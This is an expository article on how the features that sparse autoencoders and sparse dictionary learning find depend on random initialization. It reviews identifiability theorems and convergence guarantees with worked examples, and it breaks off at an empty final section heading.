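# How Much the Features Found by Sparse Dictionary Learning Depend on Initialization

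## Sparse dictionaries, sparse autoencoders and the random start

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods that describe data as sums of a few directions drawn from a long learned list, the dictionary. It began in neuroscience and signal processing, where it was applied mainly to images. Researchers now apply it to the internal activity of neural networks, usually by training a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They hope that each direction in the dictionary will correspond to something the larger network represents, such as a language or a topic. Training starts from random numbers, and two runs that differ only in those numbers can produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two runs on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of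 their directions. This raises the question of how much of a dictionary reflects the network under study and how much reflects the random start.

### From neurons to directions

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, with one number for each unit, or neuron. One way to interpret a layer is to look for the inputs that make each neuron respond. This works for some neurons, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give the example of a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, they found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

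The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than the layer has dimensions and gives each feature its own direction across many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studied this in very small networks, including one with five features and only two dimensions. That many directions cannot all be orthogonal, so a reading along one picks up interference from others.

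Sparsity makes the interference tolerable. For example, two features that are never negative can share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. If they are rarely active together, a positive h almost always means f₁ is active, and a negative h almost always means f₂ is. A ReLU decoder, which sets negative values to zero, can then recover f₁ from h and f₂ from −h. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that in this setting a ReLU decoder's error vanishes as the features become sparser, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

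Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. As Shi and colleagues point out, features with perfectly orthogonal directions also produce them if those directions aren't aligned with the neuron axes. In both cases, the remedy is to look for directions rather than study individual neurons. But treating features as directions is itself a simplifying assumption. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature as any geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it, which allows for curved structures that no single direction captures.

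### The model x = Af

Write x for one activation vector, a list of m numbers. The model behind all dictionary methods is

x = Af = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … + fₙaₙ.

The matrix A is the dictionary, and each of its n columns is an atom. The number of atoms, n, is the dictionary's width. The vector f, called the code, gives the amount of each atom in x, and nearly all its entries are zero. A dictionary with more atoms than the data has dimensions (n > m) is overcomplete. For example, *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (Mairal, Bach and colleagues, 2009) describes image patches of 10 × 10 pixels, so m = 100, with a dictionary of 200 atoms, of which a given patch might use ten. Real data fit the model only approximately, so researchers write x ≈ Af.

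If A is overcomplete, any vector x that has a code has infinitely many, because there are more unknowns than equations. The problem is solvable only if the code is required to be sparse. Even when A is known, finding the exact sparsest code is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Dictionary learning is harder still because A is also unknown. In synthetic experiments, researchers generate the data from an A they choose, so its columns are the ground-truth features, but for a real network they have to assume that such an A exists.

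Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, used the model to account for the response properties of cells in the primary visual cortex, and were particularly interested in the overcomplete case. Most of the work applying sparse coding to language models came after *Toy Models of Superposition*. In 2022 Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, generated toy activations from twice as many features as dimensions. They were slightly surprised to find that a simple autoencoder recovered the features themselves as well as reconstructing the data. Their results on a small language model looked different enough from the toy results that they called for further experiments. In autumn 2023 Cunningham and colleagues built on that report in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly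 Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which states that finding features in superposition is the problem of sparse dictionary learning. The same autumn, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Classical methods run a separate optimization to find the code of every input. An SAE replaces this with a single calculation. Its encoder, a matrix E with one row per atom, turns an activation vector into a code, and its decoder turns the code back into an activation vector. In the ReLU version,

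f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)  and  x̂ = Af + b,

where b and c are learned offsets and x̂ is the reconstruction. The decoder matrix A is the dictionary. One unit of the middle layer, together with its encoder row and its atom, is a latent. Training adjusts all the weights by gradient descent to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁,

the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This L1 penalty stands in for the quantity of real interest, the number of nonzero coefficients (L0). As Barez and colleagues explain, the derivative of L0 is zero almost everywhere, so it gives gradient descent nothing to follow.

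Bricken and colleagues chose this design over classical dictionary learning partly because it scales to billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot access. The drawback is a weaker search for codes. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) argue in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that a nearly linear, single-pass encoder is probably not expressive enough to find the codes that a proper sparse-coding solver would find.

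The common variants differ mainly in how they make the code sparse:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and relies on the L1 penalty for the rest.
- A TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scaled to 16 million latents on GPT-4, keeps the k largest latents for each input and drops the penalty.
- A BatchTopK SAE, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps an average of k latents per input across a batch, so that one input may use more than k and another fewer.
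- A JumpReLU SAE, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues' *Jumping Ahead* (2024), gives each latent a learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged and sets the others to zero, with a penalty on L0.

The last three avoid a known defect of the L1 penalty, which shrinks coefficients even when the feature is clearly present. Gao and colleagues also add an auxiliary loss to reduce dead latents, which never or almost never activate.

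### Differences that do not count

Suppose one run ends with the atoms a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and an input has the code (2, 1). The reconstruction is 2a₁ + 1a₂ = (2.6, 0.8). Suppose a second run ends with the same two atoms in the opposite order. Its code for that input is (1, 2), and its reconstruction is again (2.6, 0.8). Written as matrices, the two dictionaries are

A = [1  0.6; 0  0.8]  and  A′ = [0.6  1; 0.8  0],

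with a semicolon between rows. Every entry differs, yet the two runs found the same thing. An SAE behaves in the same way provided the encoder's rows move along with the decoder's columns. Two atoms have two orderings, ten atoms have 3,628,800, and nothing in the training objective prefers one of them. Any fair comparison must therefore pair up the atoms before it measures how alike they are.

The scale of each atom is also arbitrary, because doubling an atom and halving its coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged. This halves the coefficient's contribution to the L1 penalty, so without a constraint an SAE could keep lowering its loss by growing its atoms, without becoming any sparser. The usual training recipe for ReLU SAEs fixes the scale by holding every atom at length one.

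The remaining symmetry is sign, because the atom −a₁ with coefficient −2 contributes the same as a₁ with coefficient 2. This symmetry matters in classical dictionary learning, which allows negative coefficients. Most SAEs do not allow them, and Nelson and colleagues report that, as a side effect, trained dictionaries often contain both an atom and its near opposite.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) put all of this into one formula in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. Two dictionaries A and A′ are equivalent if A′ = APD, where P reorders the columns and D rescales them, with sign flips allowed. If the second run above had returned (1, 0) and (0, 1), no choice of P and D would turn one dictionary into the other, and the two runs would really disagree.

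### Why the starting point can matter

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a worse one. The L1 version of dictionary learning is convex in either the codes or the dictionary when the other is fixed, but Mairal and colleagues note that it is not convex in both together.

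The two-atom example shows why. Averaging the two equivalent solutions, atoms with atoms and codes with codes, turns both atoms into (0.8, 0.4) and the code into (1.5, 1.5). The reconstruction is then (2.4, 1.2) instead of (2.6, 0.8). The squared error rises from zero to 0.2 while the L1 penalty stays the same, so the objective is higher at the midpoint than at either solution, which cannot happen with a convex function.

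Classical algorithms alternate between two convex subproblems, solving for the codes with the dictionary fixed and then improving the dictionary with the codes fixed. This requires an initial dictionary, which Mairal and colleagues list among their algorithm's inputs. They prove that the algorithm converges to a stationary point, where the slope is zero in every permitted direction, but not that it reaches the best dictionary.

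SAEs are more complicated because a latent can switch on or off for a given input as the encoder's weights change. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) prove that a simplified loss is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed. When the decoder is fixed, the loss is convex in the encoder only within a region where the set of features each latent responds to does not change.

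Non-convexity that comes only from reordering the features is harmless, because every resulting optimum contains the same dictionary. Initialization matters if there are other optima whose dictionaries differ by more than the order of their features. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement they measured to such local optima, though they add that one might have expected different optima to overlap more than theirs did.

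### What a seed controls

A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices. In SAE training, it may set the initial weights of the encoder and decoder, the order in which batches of activations arrive, or both. Batch order can matter because each update starts from weights that earlier batches have changed. An experiment that varies both the initial weights and the batch order measures their combined effect, not the effect of initialization alone.

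Paulo and Belrose trained their SAEs on the same data in the same order and varied only the initial weights. Song and colleagues define consistency more broadly, as agreement between runs that differ only in "training randomness".

Training SAEs from the same seed can also mislead. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Balagansky and colleagues had reported good matches between its SAEs for neighbouring layers, but Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed. Some of the agreement therefore probably came from the shared initialization.

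### Three questions to keep apart

The data may not determine a single dictionary. If two dictionaries fit equally well and equally sparsely, and neither is a relabelling of the other, more training cannot resolve the ambiguity. Identifiability rules out this ambiguity, but good reconstruction does not guarantee identifiability. Tang and colleagues show a synthetic case with four ground-truth features in which the reconstruction error is close to zero, yet none of the learned atoms matches any of the four.

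Even if there is a unique best dictionary, training may not reach it from most random starts. In a 2022 report, Conjecture argued that there are many ways for a dictionary to be wrong and only one way to be right, so two separately initialized dictionaries of the right width should agree. This argument assumes both that the right dictionary is unique and that training finds it. Disagreement between two runs does not by itself show which assumption failed.

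Nelson and colleagues treat agreement between runs as a prerequisite for claiming that a dictionary describes the network, since dictionaries that differ from one another cannot all be correct. Agreement is not sufficient, because two runs can agree on something that has little to do with what the network computes. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously, as it found that standard measures of SAE quality were broadly similar for trained language models and for models with random weights. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description, though they thought the recurrence of similar features in different models favoured the view that features are real.

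## When the data permit only one dictionary

Suppose that every activation vector in a dataset is exactly a weighted sum of at most k atoms from a dictionary of width n. The dictionary is identifiable from the data if every dictionary of width n that also reconstructs each vector from at most k atoms has the same atoms, up to reordering and rescaling. Identifiability depends only on the atoms and codes that generated the data, not on any algorithm, so one can study it without training anything.

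If k = 1, each vector is a multiple of one atom, so the data lie on n lines through the origin, and each line gives one atom up to sign and scale. If k = 2, the data lie on planes, one for each pair of atoms that occur together, and each atom lies along a line where several planes meet. Another dictionary that fits the data would have to produce the same planes from pairs of its own atoms, so its atoms would have to lie along the same intersections.

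### The spark condition

This argument can fail if planes also meet where they share no atom. For example, take k = 2 and the atoms (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The vector (1, 1, 0) is both the sum of the first two atoms and the fourth minus the third, so it has two different 2-sparse codes.

The spark condition excludes such cases. A dictionary A satisfies it at sparsity level k if, for any two codes f and f′ with at most k nonzero entries each, Af = Af′ implies f = f′. The difference between two such codes has at most 2k nonzero entries, so the condition amounts to requiring that every set of 2k atoms be linearly independent. (The spark of a matrix is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns, which here must exceed 2k.)

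An overcomplete dictionary needs at least 2k dimensions to satisfy this condition. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) points out that almost every matrix with that many rows satisfies it, however many columns the matrix has. Checking whether a particular matrix does is NP-hard.

### Hillar and Sommer's theorem

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the spark condition is enough if the data are rich enough. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k atoms out of n. For any n and k, there is a set of

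N = k · C(n, k)²

k-sparse codes that every dictionary satisfying the spark condition turns into data with only one sparse explanation.

Song and colleagues call this set of codes a witness set and adapt the theorem to pairs of SAEs. In their version, if A and A′ both satisfy the spark condition and rebuild the witness data exactly from k-sparse codes, then A and A′ are the same up to the order, sign and scale of their atoms. The original theorem is stronger because it requires only the dictionary that generated the data to satisfy the spark condition.

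The proof follows the geometry above. For each group of k atoms, the witness set contains k · C(n, k) codes that use exactly that group, chosen so that any k of them are linearly independent. A competing dictionary has only C(n, k) groups, so by the pigeonhole principle it must use the same group for at least k of the resulting vectors. Those k vectors span a k-dimensional space, so the original group and the competing group span the same space. Repeating the argument pairs every group in one dictionary with a group in the other. Intersecting the spaces of groups that share all but one atom gives matching spaces of k − 1 dimensions. Further intersections give matching lines, which correspond to the individual atoms.

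### How much data is enough

For a width of 16 and k = 3, there are C(16, 3) = 560 groups of three atoms. The theorem's witness set therefore has 3 × 560² = 940,800 codes, or 1,680 per group. Song and colleagues ran a synthetic test at this width and sparsity with 50,000 samples. That is about 89 per group, and roughly a nineteenth of the number in the witness set.

That shortfall does not mean that their data left the dictionary undetermined. The theorem's number is sufficient, and nobody has shown it to be necessary. It is large because the pigeonhole step guards against the most awkward way in which a competing dictionary could divide up the samples. Other arguments need far fewer:

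| Guarantee | Sufficient number of samples | Width 16, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer: one set of codes for every dictionary that satisfies the spark condition | k · C(n, k)² | 940,800 |
| Hillar and Sommer: random groups and coefficients, 95% probability | (k + 1) · C(n, k) / 0.05 | 44,800 |
| Garfinkle and Hillar: chosen groups, allowing for noise | n(k − 1) · C(n, k) + n | 17,936 |
| Hillar and Sommer: k + 1 random codes for every group, probability one | (k + 1) · C(n, k) | 2,240 |

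The 50,000 samples exceed all but the first of these. Hillar and Sommer drew coefficients uniformly between 0 and 1, and Song and colleagues drew them from a Gaussian, but the argument works for any continuous distribution.

Garfinkle and Hillar need fewer samples because they use only some of the groups. If the 16 atoms are arranged in a circle, the 16 sets of three neighbours are enough, because each atom is the only one common to the three sets that contain it. They also show that the full spark condition is not always necessary. Their example has k = 2 and six atoms in five dimensions, with the sixth atom equal to the sum of the first, third and fifth. This dictionary fails the condition, but data from neighbouring pairs alone are enough to identify the dictionary. The minimum number of samples remains an open problem.

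Real SAEs are trained on far too few samples for these formulas to guarantee a unique dictionary. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ possible groups of active atoms, so even the smallest formula in the table requires more than 10⁹⁸ samples. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs of this size on 512 million activations.

### When two TopK SAEs must agree

Song and colleagues give three conditions that together force two TopK SAEs trained on the same data to learn the same dictionary:

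- **Exact sparsity.** Every code has at most k nonzero entries.
- **Reconstruction.** The error is zero, or nearly zero, on data that include a witness set.
- **Round trip.** If the decoder turns a k-sparse code f into the vector Af, the encoder turns that vector back into f, at least approximately.

The round trip is included because an exact round trip implies the spark condition. If the spark condition failed, two different k-sparse codes f and f′ would produce the same vector. The encoder returns only one code for each vector, so the round trip would fail for at least one of them.

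A TopK SAE has exact sparsity by construction. Researchers can measure its reconstruction error on real activations and estimate its round-trip error by decoding and re-encoding sample codes. They cannot check whether the data include a witness set, because that depends on the unknown codes that generated the activations. Song and colleagues therefore treat agreement between SAEs on language-model activations as evidence of approximate consistency, without claiming a formal guarantee.

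In the first version of *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) wrote that TopK training "directly optimizes for the mathematical prerequisites" of the theorem. The 2026 version rightly drops this claim, because the loss measures only reconstruction error and contains no term for the round trip. The proof also assumes an encoder that can return negative coefficients. TopK SAEs typically cannot, because they apply a ReLU, so the result does not carry over to these SAEs unchanged.

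The theorem doesn't cover ReLU SAEs, because their number of active latents varies from input to input. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a guarantee for SAEs in a much narrower setting. It proves that the true features minimize the loss in the limit where almost every input contains only one feature, if the SAE is wide enough and no two feature directions have a positive inner product.

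### A synthetic test with a known answer

The 50,000-sample test compared the two designs on data with a known dictionary. Song and colleagues drew 16 ground-truth features at random in 8 dimensions and made each sample from three of them, with Gaussian coefficients. They gave the SAEs the correct width and the TopK version the correct k, then trained from five seeds that differed in the initial weights. They scored recovery by pairing learned atoms with true features to maximize the average absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 when recovery is perfect.

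The TopK SAE scored 0.97 and the ReLU SAE 0.63. The TopK score climbed steadily until it levelled off, while the ReLU score rose to 0.72 and then fell back. Further training had moved the ReLU SAE's atoms away from the true ones, which suggests that its low score was at least partly due to the L1 objective and not just to unlucky initialization.

The test shows that, in a very small problem with the right settings, TopK training could come close to the unique answer from random initial weights. Song and colleagues present this as validation of their theory, but the uniqueness theorem would be true even if every run had failed.

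### Adding a margin for error

The spark condition doesn't guarantee any margin for reconstruction error. Two unit-length atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are linearly independent, so they satisfy the condition for k = 1. But they are only about 0.14 apart, so a small reconstruction error can make them indistinguishable.

The restricted isometry property (RIP) adds a margin. It requires that

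(1 − δ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Af‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖f‖²

for every sufficiently sparse code f, so that decoding roughly preserves length. For a pair of unit-length atoms, δ is simply the absolute value of their cosine similarity, here 0.99. If the property holds with δ below 1 for all codes with up to 2k nonzero entries, the spark condition follows, because the difference between two distinct k-sparse codes cannot decode to zero. A smaller δ keeps their reconstructions further apart.

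Checking RIP directly would mean going through every possible group of atoms. Nelson and colleagues instead define an approximate RIP that covers only combinations that occur in the data. Each pair of independently drawn inputs gives a set S, which contains every atom active in either input's code. For essentially all such sets, the inequality must hold for every code that uses only atoms in S. Equivalently, all the eigenvalues of A_SᵀA_S must lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, where A_S is the matrix whose columns are the atoms in S.

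To estimate how well a trained SAE meets the condition, they average the squared distances of these eigenvalues from 1. But one eigenvalue can be far from 1 even when the average is small. With k = 40, S can contain 80 atoms, so the average alone rules out a zero eigenvalue only if it is below 1/80, or 0.0125. On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, they measured averages between 0.11 and 0.18, which are compatible with good conditioning but do not prove it.

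### One dictionary, different codes

Two runs with identical dictionaries can still assign different atoms to the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.2) that, for a suitably chosen dictionary, given any continuous k-sparse encoder, there is another encoder that achieves the same error bound with the same dictionary but activates different atoms on some inputs.

A small version of their construction has k = 2 and four atoms in the plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), and the vectors (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) scaled to length one. The input (3, 3) is 3 times the first atom plus 3 times the second, and also about 2.24 times the third plus 2.24 times the fourth. Both codes are exact, non-negative and equally sparse. One encoder could always use the first pair of atoms and another the second pair, yet a comparison of their dictionaries would show perfect agreement.

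The four atoms violate the spark condition, since no four vectors in a plane are linearly independent. The theorem therefore shows that this behavior is possible, but not how often it occurs in trained SAEs, so it gives little support to the paper's broader statement that different training runs are likely to produce different dictionaries and codes. Because the behavior is possible, agreement between dictionaries and agreement between codes need to be measured separately.

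### When low error forces near-agreement

Theorem 3.6 goes in the other direction. It concerns two SAEs that both satisfy approximate RIP with δ below 1 and reconstruct every input to within a distance ε. It also makes assumptions about the data and the codes:

- For each atom, there are two observed groups of active atoms that have only that atom in common, and no two atoms always occur together.
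- Within each observed group, the coefficients vary enough to fill a region of k-dimensional space.
- The inputs have bounded length, and each code has the best possible coefficients for the atoms it uses.

If ε is small enough, the two dictionaries and their codes must nearly match, apart from order and sign. The proof resembles Hillar and Sommer's but uses approximate rather than exact equality. Each group of atoms in one SAE must span nearly the same space as some group in the other. If two groups in one SAE share exactly one atom, the corresponding groups in the other must also share exactly one, and these two shared atoms correspond to each other.

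The distance between partners is at most

2(1 + 2/α)η, with η = 2√k · ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)) and α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²).

The constant ζ measures how varied the codes are. For k = 40 and δ = 0.5, the bound is about 132ε/ζ. This bound and the corresponding bound for the codes both shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

The assumption about varied coefficients replaces a weaker one that was not enough for the proof. After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues translated the argument into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that the proof requires a varied batch of inputs that share a group in both SAEs. Such a batch must exist if the coefficients fill a region of positive volume, because the second SAE can divide that region among only finitely many groups.

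That repair makes the theorem valid but leaves its constants extremely weak. The formula for ζ divides the volume of the region by the number of possible groups, multiplies the result by a constant, and raises the product to the power k. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, ζ is far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ relative to the size of the codes, and the permitted error is even smaller. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had mean squared errors between 0.15 and 0.18 on normalized inputs. The theorem therefore describes what happens as the error approaches zero, and it cannot be used to certify a dictionary trained on real activations. It does show that conditioning and variety are worth measuring.

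### Nested features and unknown width

Real concepts can easily break the requirement that some pair of groups share only a given atom. Suppose a feature for potatoes is active only when a feature for food is active too. Any two groups that contain the potato atom then also share the food atom. Writing a₁ for food and a₂ for potatoes, an input with the code (2, 1) satisfies

2a₁ + 1a₂ = 2.5a₁ + 1(a₂ − 0.5a₁).

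The right-hand side replaces the potato atom with a different direction and is just as sparse, so no amount of data of this kind can distinguish the two. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) discuss this ambiguity and note that both versions of each feature are active on exactly the same inputs. The pattern of activity can therefore be unique even though the directions are not.

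The theorems above also assume a known dictionary width, but nobody knows the right width for a real network. Some upper limit on width is necessary, because a dictionary with one atom per data point would reconstruct all the data from 1-sparse codes. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) handles an unknown number of features by identifying the smallest set that explains the data. Peng and colleagues prove a broader result for exact reconstructions, assuming a one-sided form of RIP and very rich codes. If the true dictionary uses at most k atoms per input, no other dictionary can reconstruct every input using fewer than k atoms each, and any dictionary with fewer total atoms than the true one must use at least 2k on some inputs.

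If the assumed width is too large, part of the dictionary may still be identifiable. In the circular arrangement of 16 atoms with k = 3, Garfinkle and Hillar's formula guarantees recovery of 14 true atoms at an assumed width of 17 and 12 at a width of 18, given enough data. At a width of 24, it guarantees none.

### Uniqueness does not guarantee arrival

All these theorems assume dictionaries that already reconstruct the data well, so they do not apply to a run that stalls at a poor solution, nor do they show how to prevent stalling. Hillar and Sommer list convergence among the questions they do not address. Nelson and colleagues encountered this problem in practice. When they gave their SAE a more expressive encoder, its error on Pythia-160M fell, but its dictionaries agreed less from run to run. They concluded that optimization was the main remaining obstacle.

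## Why convergence proofs assume a start near the answer

Most theorems about reaching the true dictionary concern alternating minimization, the classical method that switches between estimating codes and improving the dictionary. In *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015) set out to explain why this simple heuristic works. At the time, it ran faster, needed less data and found better solutions than the algorithms that came with proofs. Their explanation and the other guarantees for standard versions of the method cover only runs that start near the true dictionary.

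### One round of the algorithm

Versions of alternating minimization differ in how they carry out the two steps of a round. Some estimate the codes by solving an L1 problem, while others take the inner product of each input x with each atom and set the small results to zero. The Method of Optimal Directions (MOD) updates the dictionary by solving the whole least-squares problem, while other versions take a single gradient step.

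Suppose the true atoms are a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1), and every input is one of them or its negative. The current estimates are â₁ = (0.96, 0.28) and â₂ = (−0.28, 0.96), each about 0.28 from the truth. The input x = a₁ has inner products 0.96 and −0.28 with them. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the first and removes the second, so the code uses the right atom with the right sign. The reconstruction is 0.96â₁, which leaves the residual

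x − 0.96â₁ ≈ (0.08, −0.27).

The perfect correction, a₁ − â₁ = (0.04, −0.28), points in nearly the same direction as the residual. Adding half the residual to â₁ reduces its distance to a₁ from 0.28 to 0.15, and another round reduces it to 0.07.

For the input −a₁, the coefficient and the residual both change sign. The algorithm multiplies the residual by the sign of the coefficient, so it makes the same correction as for the input a₁. If the coefficient had the wrong sign, the correction would push â₁ away from a₁.

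### From correct signs to a smaller error

Real inputs usually combine several atoms. The inner product of an estimated atom with an input is then

⟨âᵢ, x⟩ = fᵢ⟨âᵢ, aᵢ⟩ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ fⱼ⟨âᵢ, aⱼ⟩.

When âᵢ is close to aᵢ, the first term is close to the true coefficient fᵢ. The sum is interference from the other active atoms. It stays small if the true atoms are nearly orthogonal and the coefficients have random signs, so that much of it cancels.

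Arora and colleagues assume that every nonzero coefficient has a size of at least C, and they keep inner products of size C/2 or more. As before, let m be the number of dimensions, n the number of atoms and k the number active in an input. They prove that if every estimated atom is within a distance of order 1/log m of its true partner, the code almost always has the correct active atoms and signs. (An SAE encoder performs much the same calculation if its rows equal the atoms, but an SAE has to learn those rows during training.)

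Once the signs are right, the average update direction for atom i is, up to a negligible term,

gᵢ = pᵢqᵢ(λᵢâᵢ − aᵢ + εᵢ).

Here qᵢ is the probability that the atom is active, pᵢ is the average size of its coefficient when active, and λᵢ is the cosine similarity between âᵢ and aᵢ. The vector εᵢ is leftover interference, of length at most order k/m. The algorithm subtracts a multiple of gᵢ from âᵢ. Since λᵢ is close to 1, this moves âᵢ towards aᵢ.

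The squared distance to the true atom therefore shrinks by a constant factor in each round, apart from a small added error. The smaller distance keeps the signs correct in the next round, so the same argument applies again. Progress stops when the distance reaches a floor of order √(k/m), though a modified update rule lowers the floor to a negligible level.

Arora and colleagues describe the process as gradient descent on an unknown convex function. The problem would be convex if the algorithm had the true codes. The algorithm has only estimated codes, but as long as their signs are right, its updates point in roughly the direction the true codes would give.

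### Where the argument breaks down

With a random start in 768 dimensions, the size of Pythia-160M's activation vectors, the cosine similarity between an estimated atom and any true atom is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036. If ten atoms are active and their coefficients are all 1 or −1, the atom's own term in the inner product above has a size of about 0.036, while the other nine terms together come to about 0.11. The sign of the inner product is therefore only weakly related to the sign of fᵢ.

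A threshold of 0.5 would set nearly every coefficient to zero, so the dictionary would barely change. A lower threshold would keep more coefficients, but many would belong to the wrong atoms or have the wrong sign. Each atom's update would then average over many inputs that don't contain that atom.

Symmetry adds another difficulty. In *Convergence radius and sample complexity of ITKM algorithms for dictionary learning*, Schnass (2015) notes that reordering atoms and flipping their signs gives every solution with n atoms 2ⁿn! equivalent versions, or about 3.7 billion for ten atoms. A local proof measures progress towards the version nearest the start, but a random start may be about equally far from a great many of them.

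A bad start can also stop the algorithm completely. In the two-atom example, suppose the estimates are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), each 0.63 from the nearest true atom. The input (1, 0) has inner products 0.6 and 0.8 with them. Both pass the threshold, and

0.6(0.6, 0.8) + 0.8(0.8, −0.6) = (1, 0).

The reconstruction is perfect, as it is for (0, 1). The dictionary never changes because there is no residual to correct, even though both atoms are wrong and every code uses two atoms instead of one.

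If the algorithm kept only the largest inner product for each input, the same start would succeed. One round would reduce both distances from 0.63 to 0.36. The basin of attraction therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the data.

### How close the start must be

Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization*, analyzed a version of alternating minimization that finds codes by L1 minimization and updates the dictionary by least squares. L1 minimization can magnify errors in the dictionary. Their bound on the error in each coefficient is 9k times the error in the atoms, where k is the number of atoms used in each sample. The algorithm discards any coefficient smaller than this bound, which can remove small true coefficients but never keeps an atom that the sample doesn't use. The starting dictionary has to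 be extremely accurate to keep the magnified error small.

Chatterji and Bartlett (2019), in *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning*, replaced the standard L1 step with one designed to tolerate errors in the dictionary. They also changed the error measure to the largest discrepancy in any single entry of the dictionary matrix.

Ruetz and Schnass (2023), in *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning*, studied MOD and the online algorithm of Mairal and colleagues, using simple thresholding to find the codes. Earlier theorems assumed that all atoms are active about equally often. Their theorem allows some atoms to be much rarer than others, which is more realistic.

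| Theorem | Required start | Limit on active atoms k | Progress per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Each atom within 1/(2592k²) | Order m^(1/6) | Error at least halves |
| Arora and colleagues | Each atom within order 1/log m | Order √m/log m | Error shrinks by a constant factor, down to a floor |
| Chatterji and Bartlett | Each entry within C_b/(2k) | Order √m | Error falls to 7/8 |
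| Ruetz and Schnass | Each atom within order 1/log n, or farther under extra conditions | Order m/log n in the simplest case | Error falls to 3/4 or less, down to a target accuracy |

The theorems of Arora and colleagues and of Ruetz and Schnass also assume a limit on the combined error, so that small errors in many atoms can't all point the same way and add up.

The extra conditions in the last row allow starts at almost the maximum distance of √2, the distance between two perpendicular atoms of length one. Each estimated atom must be more similar to the true atom it estimates than to any other true atom, by a factor of order log n. The starting atoms must also be fairly dissimilar to one another. Under these conditions, the start must make it possible to match each estimate to its true atom, but none of the estimates has to be accurate.

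Conditions stated with "order" omit constants that can make them much stricter. For k = 10, Agarwal and colleagues require every initial atom to be within about 0.000004 of the true one. With the constants filled in, their limit on k allows k = 10 only in more than 2 × 10¹⁵ dimensions.

### A worked case with ten active atoms

In Chatterji and Bartlett's theorem, C_b = 1/(2000M²), where M is the largest size a coefficient can have. The nonzero coefficients have a mean square of 1, so M cannot be less than 1. With k = 10 and M close to 1, C_b is about 0.0005, and every entry of the starting dictionary must be within

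C_b/(2k) = 0.000025

of the true value. The typical entry of a random unit vector in 768 dimensions is 0.036, which is more than 1,400 times as large.

With unlimited data, each update from a permitted start would reduce the largest error to at most 3/4 of its previous bound. Sampling noise can add up to 1/8 of that previous bound, which gives the factor of 7/8. At that rate, reducing the error bound a thousandfold takes 52 updates.

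In fact, the theorem doesn't apply in 768 dimensions at all. Its assumption A3 limits the size of every entry in the true dictionary to C_b/k, which is 0.00005 here. (The corrected paper prints the limit as C_b/ε, but its proofs use C_b/k.) An atom of length one can have entries that small only if there are at least

(k/C_b)² = 20,000² = 400 million

dimensions. The paper's separate limit on sparsity, k ≤ C_b√m, leads to the same number.

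The radius is fairly loose in a space that large, because an error of 0.000025 in all 400 million entries adds up to a distance of 0.5. But a random start still falls outside the radius. At the minimum dimension, every entry of a true atom must be 0.00005 or −0.00005, so a start within the radius has the correct sign in every entry, while a random start would get about half the signs wrong.

### A withdrawn claim about random starts

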